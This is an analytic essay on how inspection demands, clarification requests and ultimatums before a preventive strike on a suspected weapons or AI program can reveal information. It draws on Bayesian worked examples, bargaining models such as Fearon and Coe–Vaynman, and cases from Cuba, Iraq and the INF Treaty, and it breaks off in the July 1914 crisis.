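# Inspection demands, clarification requests and ultimatums before a strike on a suspected weapons or AI program

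## What a demand made before a strike can show

A government that suspects a rival of secretly building a weapon can attack the suspected program, wait for more evidence, or make a demand first. Governments have made such demands over Soviet missiles in Cuba and over nuclear programs in North Korea, Iraq and Iran. Other attackers have struck without first asking to inspect the site, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Writers on arms control now ask whether governments could make similar demands about data centers, the buildings full of computer chips where companies and governments train artificial intelligence (AI) models.

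Demands made before a strike take three main forms. A *clarification request* calls for a state to explain a suspicious fact, such as an odd purchase or a new building at a closed base, without letting anyone in. An *inspection demand* calls for the state to give outsiders access to a named site, records or people. An *ultimatum* sets a deadline and threatens a penalty for refusal. One message can combine these forms. For example, a government that gives a rival a week to open a site or see it bombed has issued both an inspection demand and an ultimatum.

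### Preventive strikes and the two errors

RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, classifies attacks by the danger that prompts them. A *preemptive* strike targets an enemy that the attacker believes is about to attack. The usual example is Israel's attack on Egypt at the start of the Six-Day War of 1967. A *preventive* strike responds to a danger that may arise later, most often because the attacker expects the military balance to shift against it. RAND counts both the Osirak raid and the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 as preventive. International law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defense but usually does not accept a preventive one. Official language often blurs the distinction, as when the US National Security Strategy of 2002 used "preemption" for both.

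Governments make such demands mostly before preventive strikes. A weapons program normally takes years, which leaves time for inspections, while a government that expects to be bombed within hours has no time for them. Preventive attackers are also more likely to be mistaken, because they have to judge a weapon that does not yet exist.

A government deciding whether to strike can make two errors. It can strike a program that does not exist (a *false alarm*), as in Iraq in 2003, or spare one that does (a *missed program*). Nuclear inspectors face the same two errors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs *safeguards*, the accounting and inspections it uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) sets the probability of falsely concluding that material is missing at around 1 percent, and lists sampling levels that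 aim to detect a real diversion with a probability of 20, 50 or 90 percent. Inspectors can choose these rates because they repeat the same measurement many times. A government considering a strike has only one case, and most of its probabilities are judgments.

### When an answer is evidence

A state's answer to a demand carries information only if a state with a program and a state without one would answer differently. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, set out the arithmetic for accusations of treaty violation, and it carries over to strikes. It is Bayes' rule:

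suspicion after the answer = (p × g) / (p × g + (1 − p) × i)

Here p is the suspicion before the demand, g is the probability that a guilty state would give this answer, and i is the probability that an innocent one would. The likelihood ratio, g/i, measures the strength of the evidence. When it equals 1, the answer leaves the suspicion unchanged.

The answer to a clarification request often proves little by itself, because a guilty state and an innocent one will both offer an innocent explanation. The answer becomes useful later if it commits the state to details that someone can check.

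Refusals are harder to interpret, because innocent states have good reasons to refuse, such as protecting military secrets. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have been useful, but they would also have given the inspectors a chance to spy. A state might have held out for the lower number because it planned to cheat or only because it feared spying. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

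Pride is another reason. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, allow for "loss of face" among the costs of an inspection, but their main concern is a weak state that gains from uncertainty about its arsenal. If inspectors show that it has no advanced weapons, an enemy that had been deterred by the uncertainty may attack, whether that enemy is the government making the demand or a neighbor. Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, trace the name for this policy, "deterrence by doubt", to an Iraqi general describing Saddam Hussein's aims. The two papers differ on how often such doubt serves peace, and the difference depends on their formal models.

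An innocent state may also fear that an inspection will help the attacker choose targets, since inspectors learn which building matters, where the entrances are and who works there. If the state believes the attack will come whatever it does, it sees nothing to gain by letting inspectors in. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly 2024) argues that threats often fail because the target doesn't believe that compliance will spare it.

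Some guilty states agree to inspections, perhaps because they trust their concealment. The IAEA's glossary describes one method, "borrowing", in which a state moves nuclear material from one plant to another between visits so that inspectors count it twice. The agency counters this by inspecting both plants at the same time or nearly so. Other states may want time, because arranging a visit can take weeks, during which they can continue work or remove equipment from the site.

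### A worked example

Suppose a government thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a rival has a secret program, and it demands access to a site. It judges that there is a 60 percent chance that an innocent state would agree and a 10 percent chance that a guilty one would. These numbers are invented for illustration.

The probability that the rival is guilty and refuses is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the probability that it is innocent and refuses is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A refusal therefore raises the probability of guilt from 40 percent to 0.36/0.60, or 60 percent. The corresponding probabilities for agreeing are 0.04 and 0.36, so agreement lowers the probability of guilt to 0.04/0.40, or 10 percent, even before any inspection takes place.

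The inspectors then search, using methods that would find a real program 70 percent of the time, and find nothing. Suspicion drops from 10 percent to about 3 percent. This slightly overstates the drop, because guilty states that let inspectors in are more likely than other guilty states to have hidden their programs well. If the search would find a well-hidden program only 30 percent of the time, an empty result leaves suspicion at about 7 percent.

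How much a demand can show depends heavily on what the government asks for. Suppose it asks for so much, such as access to every building on a military base with no limit on photographs, that only 15 percent of innocent states would agree, while 10 percent of guilty states still would.

| Demand | Answer | Probability if innocent | Probability if guilty | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
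| Moderate | Refusal | 0.40 | 0.90 | 60% |
| Moderate | Access | 0.60 | 0.10 | 10% |
| Very intrusive | Refusal | 0.85 | 0.90 | 41% |
| Very intrusive | Access | 0.15 | 0.10 | 31% |

If the rival refuses the intrusive demand, the government's suspicion rises only from 40 percent to about 41. The government learns almost nothing from the refusal, though it may look damning in a newspaper. A search would still be informative if the rival agreed to it, but under these assumptions the rival refuses 87 percent of the time.

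Refusal of even the moderate demand is a poor reason to attack. A government that struck every state that refused would hit 90 percent of the guilty states and 40 percent of the innocent ones. O'Neill insists on reporting both figures because a government that always accuses never misses a violator, but its accusations don't help distinguish guilty states from innocent ones.

### From suspicion to a decision

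Whether 60 percent suspicion is enough to act on depends on how bad each error would be. O'Neill's rule for accusations compares the expected value of acting with that of holding back. To apply it to a strike, let F be how much worse it is to strike an innocent state than to leave it alone, and M how much worse it is to leave a real program alone than to strike it. Under this rule, the government should strike when its suspicion exceeds a threshold of F/(F + M). The threshold is 50 percent if the two errors are equally bad, and 25 percent if missing a program is three times as bad as striking an innocent state.

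With the threshold at 50 percent, the government in the example would not strike on its initial suspicion, but would strike if the rival refused the moderate demand. With the threshold at 25 percent, it would strike at once if it could not ask, but would call off the attack if the rival granted access. Even a sincere demand can be useless as a test. The intrusive demand cannot change the decision at either threshold unless the rival agrees and a search follows, because 41 and 31 percent both lie between the two thresholds.

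Two reasonable officials can also draw different conclusions from the same refusal. Refusal of the moderate demand has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, so an official who began at 10 percent moves to 20 percent, and one who began at 70 percent moves to 84 percent. O'Neill makes this point about American quarrels over Soviet compliance in the 1980s, arguing that someone who already distrusts the other side needs very little evidence, and that this is consistent rather than dishonest. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, is more pessimistic. It expects the political climate between two rivals to affect how evidence is read far more often than evidence changes the climate.

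The starting suspicion also depends on how good the inspections are. If a verification system flags 90 percent of guilty states and 10 percent of innocent ones, an alarm raises a prior suspicion of 40 percent to 86 percent. Suppose a better system, with rates of 95 and 5 percent, makes the rival so unlikely to cheat that the prior falls to 5 percent. An alarm then raises suspicion to only 50 percent. O'Neill concludes that a better system can yield more ambiguous evidence, because the government has to ask whether the rival would have dared to cheat. The government should still prefer the better system, which deters more cheating and raises fewer false alarms.

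### What the demand is for

So far the example has assumed that the government wants to know the answer. Often it wants something else, or several things together.

The government making the demand may want *compliance*. Coercive diplomacy is the use of threats or limited force to make an opponent stop or undo something, and a government that practises it may already feel sure of the facts. If a threat were severe enough to make every state admit inspectors, guilty and innocent states would behave alike, so admitting them would reveal nothing. That hardly matters if the program ends. Pauly's condition, that the target expects to be left in peace afterwards, matters more, and a government that keeps adding demands after each concession destroys that expectation.

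The state making the demand may want *support from allies*. In *Coercion Through IOs*, Thompson argues that powerful states often take coercive policies to international organizations, even when they could act alone, because this informs foreign leaders and their publics about the coercing state's intentions and the likely consequences of its policy. The organizations that serve this purpose have members with diverse interests, above all the United Nations Security Council. On this account, a demand made through the Council can inform third parties even when the target replies as expected.

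A state may also make a demand to gain *legal or political cover*. RAND notes that attacks made in anticipation do heavy political damage abroad, especially when other countries do not see the danger as dire; fear of such damage helped persuade Israel not to strike Egypt first in October 1973. A refused demand reduces the damage because the attacker can claim to have tried something else.

A government that wants information from a demand should ask for something an innocent state could accept, so that a refusal is some evidence that the target is hiding something. A government that wants political cover for a strike may prefer a demand the target is sure to reject. A refusal can provide both information and cover only if the terms were moderate, so the terms are better evidence of the government's purpose than its speeches are.

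### How declarations, inspections and satellites check one another

Under most arms agreements, a state first makes a *declaration*, a formal account of its materials, sites or activities, which inspectors can then test. If a state declares N containers of uranium, and a diverter would have to empty or short-fill at least D of them to obtain a worrying amount, the IAEA calculates the number to measure as N × (1 − β^(1/D)), where β is the tolerated chance of missing the diversion. For 100 containers with 10 falsified and a tolerated miss rate of 10 percent, inspectors need to measure 21. The formula assumes that their instruments make no significant errors.

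Seals and cameras preserve *continuity of knowledge* between inspections, an unbroken record of where material or equipment has been since it was last verified. Without that record, a correct count today cannot rule out that something was removed and returned.

None of this covers a container that the state never declared. To detect undeclared work, inspectors use *environmental sampling*, in which they wipe surfaces with ultraclean cloth, or collect soil or water, and analyze the traces. If they find particles that do not fit the declared work, they ask the state to explain. Under the IAEA's rules, if the state's explanations are not adequate for the agency to do its job, it may seek a special inspection, with access beyond the routine, after consulting the state. A *challenge inspection* is a visit at short notice to a site chosen because of a specific suspicion. The host can often ask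 for *managed access*, which means agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the suspicion. The IAEA accepts such limits provided that inspectors can still establish that no undeclared nuclear work is going on. Managed access is the practical remedy for the problem with the intrusive demand in the example, because it allows a larger share of innocent states to agree.

States also watch each other without permission. *National technical means*, a phrase that SIPRI traces to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, covers a state's own satellites, sensors and signals collection. A satellite image can reveal a building that a state left out of its declaration, which helps inspectors decide where to go. It cannot show what happens inside, but inspectors can find out if they are admitted. Both kinds of evidence can be checked against the declaration, since a false statement about one site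 may contradict an image, a customs record or a swab from another.

Proposals for AI agreements use a similar arrangement. Daley describes a secretariat that would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories and ask for managed access when they do not match. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list methods that need little or no permission, such as satellite images, electricity monitoring and customs data, as well as inspections, which do need it. They concede that a state could put a data center underground and pump its heat into a large body of water, but argue that combining several imperfect methods can cover the gaps in each. How well this works depends on whether the methods fail independently. Two independent checks that each miss a hidden site half the time will both miss it a quarter of the time, but if the same tunnel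 hides the site from both, the second check adds nothing.

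## Bargaining theory: when inspection prevents a strike and when it fails

In the worked example, a rival admitted or refused inspectors with fixed probabilities. Real governments decide based on what they expect the other side to do next. Political scientists model such choices as bargaining, and *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) supplied the framework for most models relevant to preventive strikes.

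Fearon asked why states fight when both suffer losses in a war. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1, the stronger would win a war 60 percent of the time, and war would inflict losses of 0.1 on each side. The stronger state then expects 0.5 from fighting and the weaker one 0.3. Any division that gives the stronger state between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war, so it is puzzling that they don't agree on one.

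Fearon found two convincing reasons why bargaining can fail. One is *private information*. Each government knows things about its own forces and its willingness to fight that the other does not, and it can often get better terms by hiding or exaggerating them. The other is the *commitment problem*, in which one side cannot credibly promise to keep a bargain once its power has grown. Inspection can reveal private information about weapons and sites, but it does much less to solve the commitment problem unless the inspectors stay.

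### Hidden facts and future promises

In this section, the watcher is the state that might strike, and the rival is the state that might arm. If the watcher is about to strike only because it wrongly believes that the rival has a weapons program, an inspection can spare both states a war that a denial alone would not prevent.

Inspectors cannot measure willingness to fight, however, and a state may have good reason to hide even facts that would help its case. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904. Russian leaders refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because they thought Japan too weak to dare attack. Based on excellent intelligence about Russian weaknesses, the Japanese chief of staff estimated a fifty-fifty chance of winning if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not use this knowledge to gain concessions, because the Russians would not have believed a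 boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped them counter the plan.

A commitment problem can arise even when neither side hides anything. Suppose the watcher would win a war today 80 percent of the time, but only 30 percent of the time once the rival has a new weapon. The winner takes the whole prize, worth 1 per period, from then on, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per period, so fighting now is worth 0.7 per period to the watcher. Once armed, the rival can get 0.6 per period by fighting, so it will leave the watcher no more than 0.4. If all later periods together count four times as much as the present one, fighting now is worth 5 × 0.7 = 3.5. Waiting is worth at most 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6, even if the rival gives up the entire prize today. The rival would like to promise better terms later, but once armed it will have no reason to keep that promise. In Fearon's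 account, the watcher attacks to avoid the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack.

A single inspection can make matters worse by confirming that the program exists. If the inspectors find nothing, the rival may still keep the scientists and designs it would need to restart it next year.

But many expected shifts in power do not lead to war. Bas and Coe (2012) recall in *Arms Diffusion and War* that President Truman wrote a note to himself in June 1946 about dropping an atomic bomb on Stalin, yet did nothing to stop the Soviet program, which produced a test three years later. In their model, new weapons spread by chance, and war becomes more likely when the expected shift in power is large, probable and durable. They suggest that Washington held back partly because it expected the Soviets to need much longer. Other explanations are that the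 United States was unprepared for another war or had moral objections, and Truman's inaction is consistent with all three. The model does explain how a government can attack to prevent a shift that would never have come, since it has to act on its expectations.

### Programs seen only in part

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro model a rival that chooses whether to arm. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) summarizes their central result, which is that arming, or a war to prevent it, can occur only if the state watching the rival cannot fully observe that choice. A state that could fully observe it could threaten certain punishment, and the rival would not start arming.

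When the watcher cannot see whether its rival has armed, no predictable policy is stable. If the rival never armed, the watcher would never attack, and the rival could then arm safely. If the rival always armed, the watcher would always attack. In an early version of the model, as Bas and Coe describe it, the rival sometimes arms and the watcher sometimes attacks. A few of those attacks hit a state that did not arm, even though both governments reasoned correctly. Debs and Monteiro have Iraq in 2003 in mind.

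Their result makes inspection look very valuable, because seeing clearly what the rival is doing would remove the cause of war, but the early version gives the rival only one attempt at the weapon. Bas and Coe point out that secrecy then matters only until the watcher learns that a program exists. In practice, the watcher often knows about the program but is unsure how far it has advanced.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a rival that works on a weapon over many periods while the watcher gets imperfect reports of its progress. Without a deal, the watcher waits until the weapon seems imminent and then attacks. Both the program's advances and the watcher's discovery of them depend on chance, so the same two states can end up with a bomb the watcher didn't expect, a series of crises or a mistaken war.

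A hypothetical example shows how sensible waiting can lead to a mistaken war. Suppose a known program has a 20 percent chance each year of reaching its last stage, and that once it does, the watcher has a 10 percent chance each year of noticing. After one year without a warning, the watcher should estimate an 18 percent probability that the program is in its last stage. After four years without a warning, the estimate should be 52 percent, although no new evidence has arrived. A watcher that strikes at 50 percent would then attack, with a 48 percent chance of hitting a program that has not reached its last stage. If inspections raised the chance of noticing to 50 percent a year, the probability would level off at 25 percent, and the watcher could keep waiting.

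Bas and Coe report that the progress of nuclear programs, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain how most encounters between a state seeking the bomb and a potential attacker turned out. Their account competes with explanations based on fixed features of the two states, such as the cost of a war between them. But intelligence estimates are partly political, and a government that has already decided to attack may produce an alarming one.

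They also find that better monitoring, or measures that slow a program down, can encourage a state to pursue the bomb. A plausible reason is that a state confident of detecting the last stage of a rival's program has less reason to attack earlier, so the rival can start one more safely. An inspection regime could then increase the number of programs even as it makes a mistaken strike less likely.

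A deal could prevent a strike, but the rival may prefer to delay it. Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, describes an earlier version of the model, in which the hope of a "better deal" after further progress can undermine an agreement. On this account, some states invest in a program partly to get more in return for giving it up. Bas and Coe returned to the question in *Give Peace a (Second) Chance* (2018), their theory of nonproliferation deals. Coe also notes that if a preventive war became less burdensome for the United States, other states would have less reason to start programs, but Washington would have less reason to offer them concessions to stop.

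### What delay costs

A government that asks before it strikes gives the rival time. The example in which the government starts out 40 percent sure that the rival has a program can show how much time it can risk giving. Suppose a strike brings a loss of 30, whether or not there is a program to destroy, and a program left alone brings a loss of 100. If the government does nothing, its expected loss is 0.4 × 100 = 40. If it strikes at once and the strike works, its loss is 30.

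The government could instead make the moderate demand first and strike only if the rival refuses. The rival refuses 60 percent of the time, so the expected loss from strikes is 0.6 × 30 = 18. A 4 percent chance that a guilty rival grants access and is left alone adds 4, for a total of 22. Compared with an immediate strike, sparing innocent states that grant access lowers the expected loss by 10.8, while sparing guilty ones raises it by 2.8.

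Let q be the chance that a guilty state that refuses uses the delay to move its program out of reach. The government then pays for the strike and suffers the program as well. Guilty states refuse in 36 percent of cases, so:

cost of asking first = 22 + 36q

This is less than 30 only while q is below about 0.22. The figure of 22 leaves out any search that follows access, and a search improves the bargain slightly.

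| Policy | Expected cost | Better than striking at once while q is below |
|---|---|---|
| Strike at once | 30 | – |
| Moderate demand, no search | 22 + 36q | 0.22 |
| Moderate demand, search that finds 70% of programs | 20 + 36q | 0.28 |
| Very intrusive demand, no search | 30.1 + 36q | never |
| Very intrusive demand, search that never misses | 27.3 + 36q | 0.075 |

When the government makes the very intrusive demand, it still strikes in 87 percent of cases, so asking gains it nothing even if the rival cannot use the delay. Even a perfect search hardly helps, because the inspectors rarely get in.

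The value of q depends on what the rival is hiding. A government can't move a reactor in two weeks, but it may be able to truck away a stock of enriched uranium. A short deadline lowers q, but it also gives an innocent state less time to arrange access that protects its other secrets, so more innocent states may refuse inspection.

Suppose a refusal brought in allies and cut the cost of a later strike from 30 to 25. The moderate demand would then cost 19 + 36q and the very intrusive one about 25.8 + 36q, so even the very intrusive demand would be better than striking at once if q was below 0.12. A government could therefore gain from making a demand even if it learned nothing from the response, provided its allies did not mind how harsh the terms were.

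### The transparency–security trade-off

The intrusive demand fails because most innocent states refuse it. Coe and Vaynman's general explanation for such refusals is the *transparency–security trade-off*, in which access that proves compliance also reveals what an attacker could exploit.

In their model, the rival can invest in a weapon in each period, at a cost k, and succeeds with probability λ. The watcher detects an investment with probability τ. The two states can make a deal in which the rival does not arm and the watcher rewards it with better terms. The rival will keep the deal if

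δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the value the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is the most the watcher could offer as a reward. G is how much better off the rival would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished, and δ is the weight the rival gives to the next period. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, either because the watcher detects the work or because the new weapon becomes visible, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

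As an invented example, let S be 2, G be 10 and k be 0.2, and treat δ as 1. If a period's work has a 10 percent chance of success, the watcher needs about a 33 percent chance of catching cheating. If better engineers raise the rival's chance of success to 20 percent, the watcher needs about an 88 percent chance. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Sometimes satellites and spies are enough to meet it, and the states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. Otherwise, a deal requires the rival to allow more scrutiny.

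Standing inspection, unlike a single visit, can make the rival's promise believable, because a rival that broke it would probably lose the reward. Coe and Vaynman show that if opening up to inspection gave the inspecting side no military advantage, some deal would always be possible, however fast the rival could arm and however decisive the weapon. With perfect monitoring, cheating would leave both sides where they would have been without a deal, so neither would lose anything by trying one.

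Opening up to inspection usually gives the inspecting side an advantage. In the earlier example, the prize is worth 1, the stronger state would accept 0.5, and the weaker state would concede up to 0.7. If inspectors learn enough about the weaker state's defenses to raise the stronger state's chance of winning with a surprise attack from 60 to 85 percent, the stronger state now expects 0.75 from attacking, which is more than the weaker state will ever concede. Fearon used the same algebra to show how a large first-strike advantage can leave no agreement that both sides would keep.

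In that case, inspection eases the rival's commitment problem but creates one for the watcher, which cannot credibly promise to ignore what it has learned. Coe and Vaynman call the resulting limit on openness the security requirement. A deal is possible only if some level of access would expose cheating without inviting attack.

The room between those limits depends on what else the inspectors would see. A ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, requires visits to a few large plants that work slowly and are hard to disguise. A ban on turning that material into weapons would require visits to many military bases, where the work is small-scale, quick and easy to pass off as tests of ordinary explosives. A state with a free press and privately owned plants also risks less by admitting inspectors than one whose army runs the plants and helps protect the regime.

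Technology with both civilian and military uses makes monitoring harder still. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes the dilemma of states that want to limit a military technology without losing its civilian value. Coe and Vaynman give an extreme solution that the great powers could have adopted between the world wars, a ban on all mechanized vehicles. Inspectors would not have had to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, but the economic cost would have been enormous.

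The naval treaties of the same period are Coe and Vaynman's clearest evidence. The Washington and London treaties limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. Limits on air and land forces would have needed inspectors, and Britain resisted inspection. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Inspection would also have shown France how little Britain's guarantee against a German attack was worth. The great powers reached no agreement on air and land forces.

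The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles, shows how the trade-off can ease. In talks from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept their own proposal. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for access to one production facility and designed a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles. Both governments signed the treaty knowing that some cheating would go undetected.

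The INF case is good evidence that the design of an inspection matters, because the proposed procedures changed before the outcome did. It is weaker evidence for the model as a whole, because Soviet leaders also came to see inspections as less risky, and it is difficult to tell whether this led them to want a treaty or the reverse. The naval case has fewer such problems, since officials recorded their reasons during the talks. Coe and Vaynman point out that the rivalries they study account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. This shows that the cases are important, but not that the trade-off caused 40 percent of the failures.

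### A watcher that would attack the unarmed

Baliga and Sjöström are more pessimistic about inspection demands. In their model, a demand can do harm even though inspectors never make mistakes and cost almost nothing. The watcher may be a dove that never attacks, a hawk that attacks whether or not the rival is armed, or an opportunist that attacks only if it finds the rival unarmed. The rival does not know which type it faces, and the watcher does not know whether the rival is a normal state or one that might share its weapons with terrorists.

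The opportunist cannot promise to leave an unarmed rival alone, so a rival that expects an inspection has a strong reason to arm first. The rival always invests in weapons if inspections always reveal the truth, but a normal rival may not bother if it can rely on deterrence by doubt. A watcher that gives up inspections in effect promises not to attack an unarmed state.

Baliga and Sjöström then allow the watcher to send a message before the rival decides whether to arm. In one equilibrium, some opportunists demand inspections and no other type does, because only opportunists would use the result. Doves and hawks send a conciliatory message, hoping to keep the rival from arming. The message reassures the rival only if it is unlikely to come from a hawk, so the equilibrium breaks down when hawks are too common relative to doves.

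After a demand in this equilibrium, armed states admit the inspectors and unarmed states refuse. An armed state wants the watcher to see its weapons and be deterred, while an unarmed one gains nothing by showing that it is defenseless. Refusal is therefore a sign that the state is unarmed, the opposite of what it suggests in the worked example. The results differ because the rival in Baliga and Sjöström's model has either a finished weapon or none. A half-built program can provoke an attack without deterring one, so its owner has good reason to keep inspectors out. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that real programs take several steps and leave that problem to later work. The worked example is usually the better guide to preventive strikes, which target unfinished programs.

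They illustrate deliberate ambiguity with Iraq and Israel. The Iraqi example is contested. Coe and Vaynman cite research by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence that Saddam Hussein maintained ambiguity to deter Iran. The model could still describe other states, but not Iraq, the case that made the idea famous.

### Doubtful assumptions

These models treat each state as a single decision-maker. Fearon says he sets aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while others suffer for it, although he thinks such leaders matter a great deal. The models also leave out divisions within a government. During the INF talks, according to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet political leaders concluded that the military was resisting inspectors largely to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence. A watcher may therefore mistake a refusal for the considered choice of a whole government when it comes from an army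 protecting itself from embarrassment.

The models also rest on different assumptions about what each side knows about the cost of war. In Coe and Vaynman's model, both sides know what a war or an arms race would cost, and the only hidden fact is whether the rival is arming. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the watcher's eagerness to attack is private, but each side still knows the right probabilities. Real leaders exaggerate their willingness to fight and often misjudge the other side's. In the delay calculation, striking at once is worse than doing nothing if the true cost of a strike is 50. A government that believes the cost is 30 will not discover its error by inspecting its rival.

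Detection errors are another weak point. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring state can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. They say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but a higher rate would make deals harder to sustain because a state that complied might be punished anyway. False alarms are most likely when the evidence is doubtful, which is also when preventive strikes are most contentious.

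Finally, the threat of attack has to be believable. A watcher's willingness to strike is private information, so a government that would never attack may still threaten to, and a rival that has seen many empty threats may dismiss a real one. William Spaniel discusses such bluffs in *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019), with Israel's raid on Osirak as a case. If the rival thinks the watcher is bluffing, it can refuse an inspection demand whether it is guilty or innocent, so its refusal is better evidence of how it views the watcher than of whether it has weapons. The rival may also refuse if it thinks an attack is certain. In both cases, the watcher learns less from the answer.

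## Ultimatums and final opportunities

A government can make a threat more believable by setting a deadline. The deadline also puts the government at risk, because once it passes everyone can see whether the threat was a bluff.

George and Simons, in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1994), count a demand, a deadline and a threat as a full ultimatum. An ultimatum about a hidden weapon also needs an assurance of what the target gains by complying, which at the least means not being attacked. It also needs a way to recognise compliance, so that both sides know when the target has done enough. George and Simons treat both as aids to success. A state considering giving in may fear that its opponent will interpret the terms too broadly or make further demands, so it may want exact terms before it agrees.

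Compliance is easy to recognise if the demand is to admit inspectors to one building by Friday, but much harder if the demand is to surrender every chemical weapon, because no state can prove that it has none left. An ultimatum may also lack a deadline or a role for inspectors. Security Council resolution 1441 gave Iraq a "final opportunity" in 2002 and required inspectors to report on its compliance, but set no date for war. The American ultimatum of March 2003 gave Saddam Hussein 48 hours to leave the country and gave inspectors nothing to assess.

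### George's account of coercive diplomacy

Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, used the term "coercive diplomacy" only for defensive threats. He called threats used to take something of value from a victim "blackmail". A defender may want its opponent to stop an action, undo it or change its own government, and each aim is harder to achieve than the last. A target that thinks inspectors are preparing its overthrow will resist an inspection demand as if it were a demand for a change of government, even though inspection looks modest on this scale.

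George distinguishes four forms of the strategy. In the mildest, "try-and-see", a government makes a demand and waits for the effect before it adds pressure. In the "gradual turning of the screw", it announces from the start that the pressure will rise step by step. A tacit ultimatum conveys the deadline or the threat without spelling it out, for example through troop movements, and a full ultimatum states both. The last two can be hard to distinguish, as in Robert Kennedy's private warning to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, during the Cuban missile crisis.

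George and Simons find four ways an ultimatum can go wrong. The target may dismiss it as a bluff, or may believe it and still refuse because giving in would be humiliating. It may start the war itself, as Japan did in 1941 after the United States cut off its oil and demanded that it leave China. Finally, the target may accept in part or in ambiguous language, hoping that its opponent will settle for less. American officials feared this before the 15 January 1991 deadline for Iraq to leave Kuwait, and journalists reported that a partial Iraqi withdrawal was the administration's "nightmare scenario". Such a withdrawal would have left Iraq with some of its gains and weakened the coalition against it, so a government may fear partial acceptance without wanting war.

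George and Simons count two of the seven American attempts they compare as clear successes (Laos in 1961–62 and Cuba in 1962), three as failures and two as ambiguous. In both successes, President Kennedy combined threats with concessions and asked for less than he might have. The opponent also believed that the United States cared more about the outcome than the opponent did, that time was short and that escalation would be unacceptable. A government making a threat can only estimate whether its opponent holds these beliefs. The comparison also can't show how often ultimatums work, because it covers only seven cases, all of them American.

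### How often ultimatums succeed

Sweijs (2023), in *The Use and Utility of Ultimata in Coercive Diplomacy*, compiled 87 ultimatums issued between 1920 and 2020 and sorted them into four types. As the names suggest, a *dictate* comes from a much stronger state, a *conditional war declaration* from a state that is ready to fight if the target refuses, and a *bluff* from one that does not intend to carry out its threat. In a *brinkmanship* ultimatum, the sender pushes toward catastrophe in the hope that the target will back down first.

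Targets complied in almost half the cases, according to HCSS, the Hague research centre where Sweijs is director of research. In a 2017 newspaper interview republished by HCSS, when his sample held 86 cases up to 2015, he said that the sender eventually got its way in nine cases out of ten, using coercive measures or force if the target refused. The first figure matters more to a government hoping to avoid a strike, because the second includes cases where the sender got its way by going to war. Both figures probably overstate how well ultimatums work, since governments tend to send them to states they expect to beat.

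Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, asked whether ultimatums make war more likely. In 406 international crises between 1918 and 2007, full-scale war broke out in 8 of the 62 with an ultimatum (13 percent) and 49 of the 344 without one (14 percent). They argue that this is because longer negotiations often achieve no more than a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Every type of opponent that settles must receive the same terms, because otherwise those with worse terms would imitate those with better ones. The weaker types therefore settle and the stronger ones fight, as they would after an ultimatum.

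Their model also implies that a government can sincerely want a settlement and still make an offer it knows the rival may refuse. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1, and the sender expects 0.5 from war. It knows only that the rival's expected value from war is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4. An offer of 0.4 would always be accepted and would leave the sender 0.6. An offer of 0.25 would lead to war 37.5 percent of the time but leave the sender about 0.66 on average. A rejected demand therefore does not prove that the sender wanted it rejected.

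Fey and Kenkel's model leaves out two things that matter a great deal before a preventive strike. It assumes that bargaining does not change what either side would get from a war, but a rival may use the delay to move its program. It also leaves out new evidence from outside the bargaining, such as inspectors' reports. An ultimatum that lets inspectors in may therefore work better than one that only allows time for a yes or no.

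### July 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary sent an official, Friedrich von Wiesner, to examine the evidence. He reported on 13 July that Serbian officials had helped the assassins but that he had no proof against the Serbian government itself.

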